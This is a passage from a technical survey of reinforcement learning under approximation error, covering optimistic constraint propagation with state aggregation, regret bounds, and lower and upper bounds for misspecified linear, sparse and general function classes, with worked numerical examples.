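In this example, a visit to the first pair implies that the cell's value is exactly 0.50, and a visit to the second implies exactly 0.52. No candidate satisfies both constraints. Wen and Van Roy's OCP resolves such conflicts by going through the constraints from the lowest upper bound to the highest and keeping each one that is compatible with those it has already kept. It therefore keeps 0.50 and drops 0.52, regardless of which it observed first.

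If two constraints have the same upper bound, the more recent one takes priority. This second rule makes no difference in state aggregation, because two constraints on the same cell that share an upper bound are both satisfied by that value and so cannot conflict.

The highest value that the remaining candidates give a cell, its upper value, starts at infinity. After each episode, OCP updates the cells on its path:

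$$\bar Q_t(x,a)\leftarrow\min\Big\{\bar Q_t(x,a),\;r_t+\max_{a'}\bar Q_{t+1}(x',a')\Big\}.$$

This is the update OCP uses on a table, except that it now changes the value of every pair in the cell. Upper values can only fall, whereas if OCP always preferred the newest constraint, the cell's value would switch between 0.50 and 0.52 for as long as the learner visited both pairs. The disadvantage of preferring low bounds is that OCP is no longer strictly optimistic, since it values the second pair at 0.50 when it is worth 0.52.

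### At most M bad episodes

Wen and Van Roy's theorem states that OCP falls short of the best attainable reward by more than

$$2\delta H(H+1)$$

in at most M episodes. The proof has three steps:

1. A finite upper value in period t is within 2δ(H − t) of Q* for every pair in the cell. In the last period, the upper value is the reward of some pair in the cell, so it is off by at most 2δ for the others. Each earlier period inherits the error of the next one and adds up to 2δ of its own.
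2. Suppose every cell the learner visits in an episode has a finite upper value. The learner takes the action with the highest one. Both this value and that of the best action may be off by 2δ(H − t), so the choice costs at most 4δ(H − t). Adding up these losses over the H periods gives 2δH(H + 1).
3. In any other episode, consider the last visited cell whose upper value is infinite. Everything after it is finite, so its own upper value becomes finite when the episode ends. This can happen only once per cell, and there are M cells.

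With δ = 0.01 and H = 10, the threshold is 2.2, which is 22% of the largest possible total reward if each reward lies between 0 and 1. The threshold grows with the square of the horizon, and at H = 49 it equals the largest possible total, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Wen and Van Roy also give a smaller bound for episodes that add no new information. If the constraints OCP has kept already imply every constraint from the episode, OCP receives the reward it predicted. The prediction is within 2δH of the first action's true value, and that value is within 4δH of the best action's, so the loss is at most 6δH, or 0.6 in the example. If the starting state is fixed, the same bound then holds in every later episode. Constraints that OCP drops because they conflict with others do not count as implied, so an episode can leave the set of candidates unchanged without meeting this condition.

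The same lemmas imply a stronger result, which Wen and Van Roy do not state. In an episode that visits only cells with finite upper values, the update rule ensures that the predicted reward exceeds the actual reward by at most the total amount by which upper values fall after the episode. The prediction is at most 2δH below the best attainable reward, so the episode loses at most 2δH plus these drops. Once a cell's upper value is finite, it stays within 2δH of the true values in the cell, so it can fall by at most 4δH in total. The drops across all M cells therefore add up to at most 4δHM, and fewer than M episodes can have drops totaling more than 4δH. At most M other episodes visit a cell with an infinite upper value, so the loss exceeds 6δH in at most 2M episodes. With 100 cells in the example, OCP loses more than 2.2 in at most 100 episodes and more than 0.6 in at most 200.

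### Regret and the number of cells

If no reward exceeds $\bar R$ in size, the theorem gives

$$\text{Regret}(N)\le 2\bar RHM+2\delta H(H+1)N.$$

The second term grows in proportion to the number of episodes because the learner may repeat the same small mistakes forever. Counting the drops in upper values reduces this term to 2δH(N + 2M), which is still linear in N.

Some linear growth in regret is unavoidable for a learner that sees only the cells. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a noisy environment with four states, two of which share a cell but have different best actions. The learner enters either of these two with equal probability and cannot tell from its observations which one it is in. Its regret therefore grows linearly, while a tabular learner that sees the actual states has regret of order √N.

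More cells make the first term of the regret bound larger and the second smaller. If an upper bound δ(M) on the error of a partition with M cells is known, Wen and Van Roy suggest choosing the M that minimizes the sum of the two terms. Each of the H periods needs at least one cell, so M is at least H.

Suppose δ(M) = 1/M, H = 10, rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, and the learner will play 10,000 episodes. With 100 cells, the bound is 2,000 + 22,000 = 24,000. With 1,000 cells, it is 20,000 + 2,200 = 22,200. The bound is smallest at 332 cells, where the two terms are equal and it is about 13,300. With the smaller linear term, the best choice is 100 cells, and the bound is about 4,000.

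In this example, the best M and the resulting regret both grow like √N. An error of 1/M is plausible if Q* varies smoothly with a single continuous variable. With k variables, the error shrinks only like $M^{-1/k}$ and the regret bound grows like $N^{k/(k+1)}$, or $N^{5/6}$ for five variables.

In practice δ(M) is rarely known, since it depends on Q*. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) bounds the loss from a fixed partition using an error that is also unknown. It then replaces that error with an upper bound based on Bellman residuals, which a learner can compute, as a step towards adapting the partition during learning.

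### Balancing a pendulum

Wen and Van Roy tested OCP with state aggregation on an inverted pendulum. The learner pushes an 8 kg cart with a force of −50, 0 or 50 newtons every tenth of a second to keep a 2 kg pendulum upright. The reward in each episode is the time until the pendulum falls, up to one hour.

They divided the angle and the angular velocity into 31 intervals each, which gives 961 combinations, and added one cell for a fallen pendulum. With three actions, this makes 2,886 indicator functions. They compared OCP with least-squares value iteration using ε-greedy exploration and the same cells. They ran each algorithm for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 100 simulations. In a second version of the task, they added a random force of up to 2.5 newtons to every push and made the starting speed random.

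In both versions, least-squares value iteration did much better than random actions but balanced for less than two hours in total over 1,000 episodes, an average of under 7.2 seconds each. OCP's total was orders of magnitude higher. Both methods did worse with the disturbances.

Both learners used the same cells, so the choice of features cannot explain the difference. But the learners differ in how they update values as well as how they explore, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of optimism. A least-squares learner with an exploration bonus would have been a more informative comparison.

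The experiment also does not test the theorem, which requires separate cells for each period. Wen and Van Roy used the same cells in every period because the task stays the same until the hour ends. An hour contains 36,000 periods, so separate cells would make M about 104 million, far more than the 1,000 episodes played.

The result with disturbances is encouraging, but the random force was at most 5% of a full push. Larger disturbances could permanently lower OCP's value estimates, as random rewards do in the tabular case.

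### Aggregation in noisy systems

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2019) proves a guarantee for noisy systems without assumptions about the transitions. The algorithm is Q-learning with one estimate per cell. Every estimate starts at H, the highest possible value, and each update adds a bonus to the target. The bonus includes the largest difference in Q* within a cell, so the learner must know a bound on this difference.

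The nth update of a cell has weight (H + 1)/(H + n), which favours recent data. Dong and colleagues note that weighting all past updates equally could make the learning time exponential in the horizon.

They count cells per period. If M is instead the total over all periods, and each period has the same number of cells, their regret bound is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{MN}+\delta HN$$

up to logarithms. Their lower bound for δ = 0 is of order $H\sqrt{MN}$, which leaves a gap of a factor of H.

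When δ = 0, this is a polynomial guarantee for a noisy system in which only Q* has to belong to the class. With general linear features, learning under the same assumption can require exponentially many episodes. State aggregation avoids this problem because each cell's estimate is a weighted average of that cell's targets, and averaging cannot magnify errors in the targets as linear extrapolation can.

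Noise still makes learning much slower. With H = 10, 100 cells in total, δ = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound, including its constants, falls below the trivial bound of HN only after about 190 million episodes. In a deterministic system, OCP needs at most 100 episodes to give every cell it keeps visiting a finite upper value.

*Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies several agents that explore copies of the same environment and share their data. The agents add random noise to past rewards instead of using a bonus. If they store only the previous episode, aggregation again adds a term of order δ per period to each agent's regret bound. The rest of each agent's bound also grows linearly with the number of episodes, but it shrinks like one over the square root of the number of agents.

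For a version that stores all the data, they state that the loss from aggregation grows only like √N. The average loss per episode would then go to zero, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that an aggregated learner may be unable to find the optimal policy when δ > 0.

### How the error depends on the horizon

In Dong and colleagues' bound, the per-period loss from aggregation does not grow with the horizon. Many other methods lose on the order of δH per period with the same cells. One of their examples is a learner that stores past episodes and updates its estimates from a uniform sample of them.

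*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) shows how this happens in problems without a fixed end, where a cost one period later counts γ times as much, for some γ below 1. Here 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. Approximate value iteration repeatedly computes the Bellman backup and replaces the resulting values in each cell with their weighted average.

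In a simplified version of his example, odd-numbered states share one cell and even-numbered states share another. State 1 has zero cost and leads back to itself. In state 2, the learner can move to state 1 at zero cost or stay at a cost of κ per period. Each remaining odd state has a one-time cost of 2δ and leads to state 1, while each remaining even state gives a one-time reward of 2δ and leads to state 2.

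If the average gives all states equal weight and there are many of them, the states that cost 2δ dominate the odd cell. They lead to state 1, which has the same estimate as they do, so the method counts the one-time cost again in every future period. The odd cell therefore appears to cost 2δ/(1 − γ), and the even cell appears to earn the same amount. In state 2, the learner then prefers to stay and pay κ whenever κ is below

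$$\frac{4\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it would pay up to 3.96 per period to avoid a free move.

If the average instead weights states by how often the resulting policy visits them, states 1 and 2 dominate their cells. Both cells then have a value of about zero, and the learner moves to state 1. Van Roy proves that with such weights the loss per period is at most 2γδ as γ approaches 1. But the weights and the policy depend on each other, so a consistent solution may not exist, and he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one in general. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends an earlier bound on the error in the values themselves to soft aggregation, in which a state can belong partly to several cells.

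| Method | Long-run loss per period | With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OCP, Wen and Van Roy's theorem | At most 2δ(H + 1) | 2.02 |
| OCP, counting the drops in upper values | At most 2δ | 0.02 |
| Optimistic Q-learning on cells | At most 12δ | 0.12 |
| Approximate value iteration, equal weights | Up to 4γδ/(1 − γ) | 3.96 |
| Approximate value iteration, weights from visits | At most 2γδ | 0.02 |

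Dong and colleagues write that OCP loses only on the order of δ per period if it settles on a fixed policy, but that it is not guaranteed to do so. The bound in the second row holds whether or not OCP settles.

A learner can also search for a good policy directly. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) studies policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities in each cell to raise the expected reward. Let ε be the largest difference between the Q-values of one action at two states in the same cell. Once no local change improves the policy, it loses at most 2ε per period, whatever the horizon. With the same cells, approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's values and acting greedily on them, can lose about ε/(4(1 − γ)) per period.

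In a simulation with 200 states and γ = 0.99, policy gradient converged to the optimal policy. Approximate policy iteration found the optimal policy in its second round, then got worse and ended up alternating between two bad policies.

The policy gradient guarantee requires more of the partition, because ε must bound the differences for every policy that treats the states in a cell alike, not just for the optimal policy. Russo also assumes that episodes start in every cell with positive probability. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but an online learner with a fixed starting state must explore to reach those cells.

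## Approximation error in linear and general classes

Wen and Van Roy left open whether a learner can handle approximation error in classes other than state aggregation, such as the span of a set of features.

Linear features are harder to handle because extrapolation can magnify errors, whereas averaging within a cell cannot. Suppose a learner with a single feature visits a state-action pair where that feature equals 0.01. If the value there differs from the best linear fit by δ = 0.01, the weight it estimates from that pair is off by 1, and so is its prediction for a pair whose feature equals 1.

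### A reward hidden by small errors

Even in a deterministic system, linear features with a small δ can be useless. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this with a binary tree like the one described for finite classes, but without noise. One state on the bottom level gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, so Q* is 1 along the path to the rewarding state and 0 everywhere else.

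Nearly orthogonal feature vectors make these values almost linear. The vectors have length about 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors is at most δ in size. In each period, the weight vector is the feature vector of the correct choice, so the linear function is about 1 at that choice and between −δ and δ at all the others. The same features work wherever the reward is, so they carry no information about its position.

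The learner has to search the tree. To come within ½ of optimal with probability 0.9, it needs on the order of

$$\min\big\{S,\;2^H,\;e^{d\delta^2/16}\big\}$$

episodes. This is exponential in H once δ exceeds a constant times √(H/d). With a horizon of 50 and δ = 0.1, 28,000 features are enough to build the example. If that many features represented Q* exactly, OCP would act suboptimally in at most 1.4 million episodes. With an error of 0.1, the reward can be in any of about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ places.

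Neither a simulator nor full knowledge of the transitions helps, because the only thing the learner doesn't know is where the reward is. The Q-function of every policy is also nearly linear, since in each period only one choice can still lead to the reward. When these Q-functions are exactly linear, a learner with random access to a simulator needs only polynomially many samples, so this guarantee fails once the errors are large enough.

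Du, Kakade and colleagues find the lower bound worrying because almost any random choice of features gives a hard example. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, describe the same features as uninformative, despite the accurate approximation these allow. They also note that the example violates the assumptions behind earlier upper bounds based on the eluder dimension. The bound is only a concern when there are many features. With 20 features and an error as large as ½, $e^{d\delta^2/16}$ is less than 2.

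### Accepting a loss of order δ√d

A learner that accepts a larger loss can avoid the exponential search. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show this first for a bandit without noise. The learner picks a core set of actions whose features cover all directions well and tries each of them once. It then fits the weights by least squares and takes the action with the highest prediction. The core set has at most about 4d log log d + 16 members, however many actions there are, and the loss is at most about

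$$2\delta\big(1+\sqrt{2d}\big).$$

The factor √d arises because the prediction for any action is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, so their errors accumulate. The learner can choose the core set so that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most √(2d), by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem on experimental design. Each reward differs from the linear fit by at most δ, so the prediction is off by at most δ√(2d), plus another δ for the action's own deviation. The learner may undervalue the best action and overvalue the chosen one, each by this total, which gives the factor of 2.

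Trying to do much better can be extremely expensive. For some features, a guaranteed loss below L requires at least

$$\frac12\exp\Big\{\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\delta}{L}\Big)^2\Big\}$$

tries on average. With 1,000 features, a learner that insists on a loss of 2δ may have to try 1.8 × 10¹³ actions, while one that accepts 92δ needs fewer than 7,800. This is consistent with the binary tree, where δ√d is about 17 and the largest possible reward is 1, so a loss of order δ√d is no guarantee at all.

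Supervised learning has no such factor when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and the average squared error after n examples is of order d/n + δ². But a learner that chooses actions by maximizing its predictions tends to choose the actions whose values it overestimates most, so its predictions must be accurate everywhere, not just on average.

How much errors grow also depends on the features. Lattimore and colleagues measure this growth with a number λ. Each choice of q test actions has a worst-case ratio, which is how many times larger a linear function can be on other actions than on those q. λ is the smallest such ratio over all choices of q actions. With q tries, a learner can estimate every reward to within any error above δ(1 + 2λ), but can't guarantee an error of δ(1 + λ). For state aggregation with one try per cell, λ is 1, so the error is at most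 about 3δ however many cells there are.

In a noisy bandit, the learner repeats the core-set experiment in phases, discards actions that look clearly worse and doubles the amount of data each time. Its regret over N rounds is of order

$$\sqrt{dN\log(AN)}+\delta N\sqrt d\,\log N.$$

The last logarithm arises because a phase may discard the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by about δ√d. A learner given δ can set its tolerance to prevent this.

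For problems with many periods, Lattimore and colleagues assume random access to a simulator and require the Q-function of every policy to be within δ of linear. Their algorithm estimates the current policy's values at a core set of state-action pairs, fits the rest by regression, switches to the greedy policy and repeats. In a discounted problem, where a reward one period later counts γ times as much, the final policy loses on the order of δ√d/(1 − γ)². With 20 features, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 447 before constants, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 100. Reducing it to 5 would require δ to be about 0.0001.

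They left open whether similar results hold for a finite horizon or for online learning. Van Roy and Dong's positive result also covers only bandits.

### Regression where the data suffice, recursion elsewhere

*Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an online algorithm for deterministic systems with a fixed starting state. The method requires only Q*, not the Q-function of every policy, to be close to the class, but it also assumes an action gap, Δ.

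For linear features, the algorithm keeps a list of state-action pairs with their exact optimal values. It processes a state as follows:

1. For each action, it computes the width used in LSVI-UCB, with a ridge penalty of Δ²/16. If the width is at most 1, it predicts the action's value by regression on the list.
2. If the width is larger, it takes the action and processes the next state in the same way. This returns the next state's value, to which it adds the reward. It then adds the pair and its value to the list.
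3. It selects the action with the highest value, follows it and processes the next state too. The value it returns for the current state is the total reward along this path.

The third step keeps errors from accumulating over the periods because the algorithm uses predictions only to select actions and never records them as values. If every prediction is off by less than Δ/2, the selected action is optimal, so the rewards along the path add up to the exact optimal value. By backward induction from the last period, every value on the list is exact.

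To bound the prediction error, let n be the length of the list. Since the width is at most 1, the squares of the regression coefficients sum to at most 1, and their absolute values therefore sum to at most √n. The approximation error then contributes at most δ√n, plus δ for the new pair, and the ridge penalty adds at most Δ/4. Each addition to the list at least doubles the determinant of the feature matrix, which limits n to 2d ln(16/Δ²). The total error therefore stays within Δ/2 if

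$$\Delta\ge4\delta\Big(\sqrt{2d\ln(16/\Delta^2)}+1\Big).$$

Under this condition, the algorithm finds an optimal policy after on the order of d log(1/Δ) episodes. With 20 features, a gap of 0.1 and total rewards between 0 and 1, the list has at most 295 entries and δ can be at most 0.0014. These figures assume one weight vector for all periods. If each of 20 periods has its own weights, dH replaces d, and the limit on δ falls to about 0.0003.

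For a general class, the algorithm looks for an action on which two functions disagree by more than g = Δ/2 − δ, even though their average squared difference over the list is at most 4δ². It evaluates such actions by recursion until none remain, then selects an action by regression. The counting argument for noisy bandits limits the length of the list:

$$n\le\Big(\frac{4n\delta^2}{g^2}+1\Big)\dim_E.$$

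The length appears on both sides because a longer list leaves more room for functions to disagree. If $4\delta^2\dim_E$ is at most half of g², the inequality gives $n\le2\dim_E$. If δ is too large, it gives no limit at all. Du, Lee and colleagues state the condition as

$$\Delta\ge6\sqrt2\,\delta\sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal Q,\Delta/4)},$$

and the number of episodes is then of the order of this eluder dimension. The number of actions affects only the search for one with enough disagreement.

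### How tight the condition is

The binary tree shows that no algorithm can tolerate a much larger error. Suppose only C left-or-right choices matter. The action gap is still 1, since the correct choice has value 1 and the wrong one 0. With a δ of order √(C/d), the reward can be hidden so that finding it takes on the order of $2^C$ episodes. If C is a large enough multiple of log(dH), that number exceeds any given polynomial in d and H. An algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes can therefore tolerate a δ of at most 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound allows an error almost that large, because the eluder dimension of a linear class is about d. Wen and Van Roy's lower bound shows that the number of episodes can't be reduced in general either.

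Du, Lee and colleagues present this as the solution to Wen and Van Roy's open problem. It solves the problem when the goal is the exact optimal policy and the gap is clear, but many tasks have no such gap. If a controller acts every hundredth of a second, one wrong action may barely reduce the total reward, and the condition then requires δ to be tiny. OCP with state aggregation needs no gap because its guarantee allows a small loss in each episode.

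If rewards are noisy but transitions are deterministic, the algorithm can return to the same state-action pair and average its rewards. The number of episodes is then polynomial in the eluder dimension and H, divided by Δ². This is consistent with the exponential lower bound for the hidden-action tree with noisy rewards, because the gap in that tree shrinks exponentially toward the bottom.

### Sparse weights in bandits

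The nearly orthogonal vectors that make the reward hard to find have many nonzero entries, and so do the weights that identify it. In *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, Dong and Yang (2023) study what changes in bandits without noise when only s weights are nonzero.

Their first algorithm lists every possible support and, for each one, a grid of possible weights. It then looks for an action on which two candidates clearly disagree, tries it and deletes at least one of them. When no such disagreement remains, any surviving candidate is within 4δ of every reward. The number of tries is at most about

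$$\Big(\frac4\delta+1\Big)^s\binom ds,$$

which is polynomial in d for a fixed s.

A second version runs a core-set experiment for each support instead of using the grid, then eliminates supports by comparing their predictions. The table gives the bounds for 1,000 features, five nonzero weights and δ = 0.01.

| Method | Loss at most | Actions tried at most |
|---|---|---|
| One core set, ignoring sparsity | 92δ | 7,750 |
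| A core set for each support, then elimination | 25δ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Elimination over a grid of weights | 8δ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |

Sparsity greatly improves the guarantee, but at this size the improvement is only theoretical, because a learner with 10¹⁴ or fewer actions would do no worse by trying them all.

Dong and Yang also prove that, for $p$ below 1, a learner can need a number of tries exponential in $s^{1-p}$ to achieve a loss of order $s^p\delta$.

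One proposed method achieves a loss of order sδ with only polynomially many tries in s when the features have a helpful structure. It compresses the features to fewer dimensions, then runs a core-set experiment. The proof sketch multiplies δ by the square root of the new dimension, but not the error that compression adds to the targets. Regression would magnify both errors, so this result looks less secure than the others.

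### Sparse weights over many periods

*Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) extends the question to several periods. It assumes that Q* is within δ of a sparse linear function in each period, that transitions may be random, and that the learner has only online access. If the number of nonzero weights is fixed, a polynomial number of samples is enough for a loss of order Hδ.

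Approximation error can grow when a learner solves the last period as a bandit, uses the result as the target for the period before, and continues backward. This method needs a function that is accurate for all actions, and a bandit learner can't provide one without increasing the error. Suppose all actions have the same feature, and every action tried so far gives a reward of 0. An untried action could still be worth 2δ or −2δ, because a shared value of δ or −δ would fit all the rewards to within δ. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 2δ in one of these cases. Du, Yang and Wang prove that a learner must sample at least 90% of the actions to guarantee, with probability 0.95, an error below 2δ for every action. If the error doubles in every period, it grows by a factor of about a million over 20 periods.

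OLIVE avoids this backward construction, but its guarantee allows a loss of order Hδ√b, where b is the Bellman rank. Du, Yang and Wang construct an environment with d features, only one nonzero weight, and Bellman rank d. The guarantee then includes the factor √d that assuming sparsity was meant to remove. This is a weakness of the known guarantee, and OLIVE's actual loss may be smaller.

Their own algorithm keeps a separate list of candidate weight vectors for each period and works forward:

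1. In the first period, it picks the candidate with the highest predicted value at the starting state.
2. It runs this candidate's policy to find out which states come next, then picks the second-period candidate with the highest average value there. It continues in this way to the last period.
3. It runs the resulting policy and measures, for each period, how far the prediction exceeds the reward plus the next period's prediction on average.
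4. If no excess is larger than about 2δ, it stops. Otherwise, it deletes the candidate from every period with a larger excess and starts again.

The best candidate for a period survives because of how the algorithm picks the next period's candidate. The best candidate's predictions are at most δ too high. The next period's prediction is, on average, at least as high as that of the best candidate there, which is at most δ too low. The excess is therefore at most 2δ, apart from sampling and grid errors. When the algorithm stops, the initial prediction is at most about δ below the optimal value, and the H excesses add up to at most about 2Hδ.

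Each round before the last deletes at least one candidate from one period, which limits the number of rounds to H times the number of candidates per period. If both the sampling error and the spacing of the grid are ε, the loss is at most 2Hδ + 6Hε, and the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{s\,d^s H^2}{\varepsilon^{s+2}}$$

episodes, up to logarithms. This resembles the learner for deterministic systems that eliminates one candidate per failure, but it also works with noise and doesn't need completeness. With 1,000 features, two nonzero weights and ε = 0.01, there are about 8 × 10¹⁰ candidates per period, and in the worst case the algorithm deletes nearly all of them one by one.

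The loss of order Hδ is almost the best possible, even for a learner that starts with a Q-function within δ of the truth. Suppose the H periods form H/T blocks, each with T left-or-right choices. A block gives a reward of δ if all its choices are correct and otherwise nothing. The learner can then approximate the value of the remaining blocks to within δ without knowing the correct choices. It needs at least $0.1\,T\,2^T$ samples to lose less than Hδ/(2T) with probability 0.9. With 100 periods and blocks of 25, a loss below 2δ takes at least 84 million samples, or 840,000 episodes. With a polynomial number of samples, the learner can handle only a logarithmic T, so it can't reduce the loss below Hδ by more than a logarithmic factor.

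### Nearly linear MDPs

Without sparsity or a gap, a learner can still tolerate errors online if the environment is almost a linear MDP. For a modelling error of ζ, rewards must be within ζ of a linear function, and the errors in the probabilities of all next states must add up to at most ζ. The Q-function of every policy is then within Hζ of a linear function, so δ is at most Hζ.

The errors in the transition probabilities must have a small sum. If each of a million probabilities is off by only 0.001, the errors can add up to 1,000. Du, Kakade and colleagues show that their exponential lower bound still applies when only the individual errors are small.

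LSVI-UCB works under this assumption with a larger bonus, but setting that bonus requires knowing ζ. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement and reduces the effect of ζ by a factor of √d. Its algorithm, Sup-LSVI-UCB, takes a tolerance τ set by the user.

| Algorithm | Regret, up to constants and other logarithms | Needs ζ |
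|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | $\sqrt{d^3H^4N}+dH^2\zeta N\sqrt{\log N}$ | Yes |
| Sup-LSVI-UCB, τ = d/√N | $\sqrt{d^3H^4N}+\sqrt d\,H^2\zeta N\sqrt{\log N}$ | No |
| Sup-LSVI-UCB, fixed τ | $\sqrt{d^3H^4\min\{d^2/\tau^2,N\}}+\sqrt{H^3N}+\sqrt d\,H^2\max\{\zeta,\tau\}N$ | No |

The one-period case shows how the algorithm works without taking ζ as an input. A learner could explore uncertain actions until their widths fall below a single threshold, then take the action with the best estimate. But it would stop too soon if the threshold were far above ζ, and explore longer than necessary if it were far below. Vial and colleagues therefore use levels with thresholds ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Once the widths fall below one level's threshold, the learner discards only the actions that are clearly worse at that precision and passes the rest to the next level.

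At the level with threshold $2^{-l}$, exploration takes about $4^l$ episodes, but the remaining actions differ in value by only about $2^{-l}$. The total regret from this level is therefore about $2^l$, which is acceptable as long as the finest threshold is about $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Because of the logarithm in the first two rows, the bound eventually exceeds HN, the most any policy can lose. A fixed tolerance avoids this and also keeps the memory and computing time per episode bounded. For d = H = 20, the long-run loss per episode is then at most about 1,800 times the larger of ζ and τ, ignoring constants and logarithms. To keep this bound below 1, when the total reward can be as high as 20, both ζ and τ must be under about 0.0006.

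### Coverage instead of linearity

Errors can grow when the learner changes its policy, even with a linear class. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) attribute part of this growth to least squares.

Suppose a learner fits a function to data from one distribution and then uses it on another, where some inputs are up to C = 100 times as likely. One candidate function is off by δ = 0.01 everywhere. Another is exact on 99% of the training data but off by 0.1 on the remaining 1%. Both have an average squared error of 0.0001, so least squares could select either. If the new distribution contains only the inputs from that 1%, the second candidate's error is ten times as large as the first's. In general, the squared error of least squares on the new distribution can reach Cδ², and more training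 data doesn't reduce it.

Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidates only on inputs where they differ substantially. With inputs $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, it chooses the function f that solves

$$\min_f\max_g\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big],$$

where the threshold τ is at least 3δ. In the example, the two candidates differ by 0.01 on most inputs, and a threshold of 0.03 excludes these. The comparison then covers only the inputs where the second candidate is far off, so it loses. Where a function is close to the best candidate, its error is at most a few multiples of δ anyway. With unlimited data, the squared error under the new distribution is of order δ², without the factor C. The amount of data needed still grows with C.

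GOLF fits Bellman backups by least squares. Amortila and colleagues replace this step with disagreement-based regression, which stops the approximation error from growing with C. Their guarantee applies to online learning in environments with small coverability, which measures how well one fixed distribution covers all the candidates' policies. Du, Yang and Wang describe the resulting loss as of order Hδ.

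The class must nearly contain the Bellman backups, so approximating Q* closely is not enough. The method must also search over pairs of functions, which adds to GOLF's computational difficulties.

Coverability differs in this respect from the Bellman rank and the Bellman eluder dimension. Both are small for a bandit with d linear features, but the bandit's loss can grow to δ√d. In the binary tree, coverability is exponential in H, so the coverability guarantee doesn't contradict the lower bound there.

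### Competing with the best policy in a set

The word "agnostic" has more than one meaning in reinforcement learning. Wen and Van Roy use it when Q* lies outside a class of value functions. In agnostic policy learning, the subject of Li's thesis, the learner starts with a set of policies, which may not include one that is optimal for the environment, and tries to do almost as well as the best policy in the set.

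The two goals can differ greatly. A Q-function that is 5 too high everywhere has an approximation error of 5, but its greedy policy is optimal. A set of policies, by contrast, does not predict rewards, so the learner cannot check the policies against a Bellman equation.

A set of policies can be hard to learn from even if it contains an optimal policy. In the binary tree, suppose the only feature is +1 for left and −1 for right. A linear policy then chooses one direction for each period. One of these policies reaches the reward, but there are exponentially many to test. Du, Kakade and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed can be exponential in the smaller of d and H, even if the linear policy separates good actions from bad ones by a clear margin and there is an action gap. However, a learner that can watch an expert follow the optimal policy needs only polynomially many samples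 to imitate it.

Li proves that when a learner has random or local access to a simulator, the worst-case sample complexity is determined by the policy set's spanning capacity, which depends only on the policies and not on the environment. Li also constructs an easy environment, with constant coverability, in which every policy-learning algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows with the spanning capacity, which is exponential in H in this case. Methods that learn value functions, however, can take advantage of low coverability.

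A small spanning capacity is not enough for sample-efficient online agnostic policy learning. Li shows that it is enough if the policy set also has the sunflower property. It is still not known which property determines the sample complexity in general.
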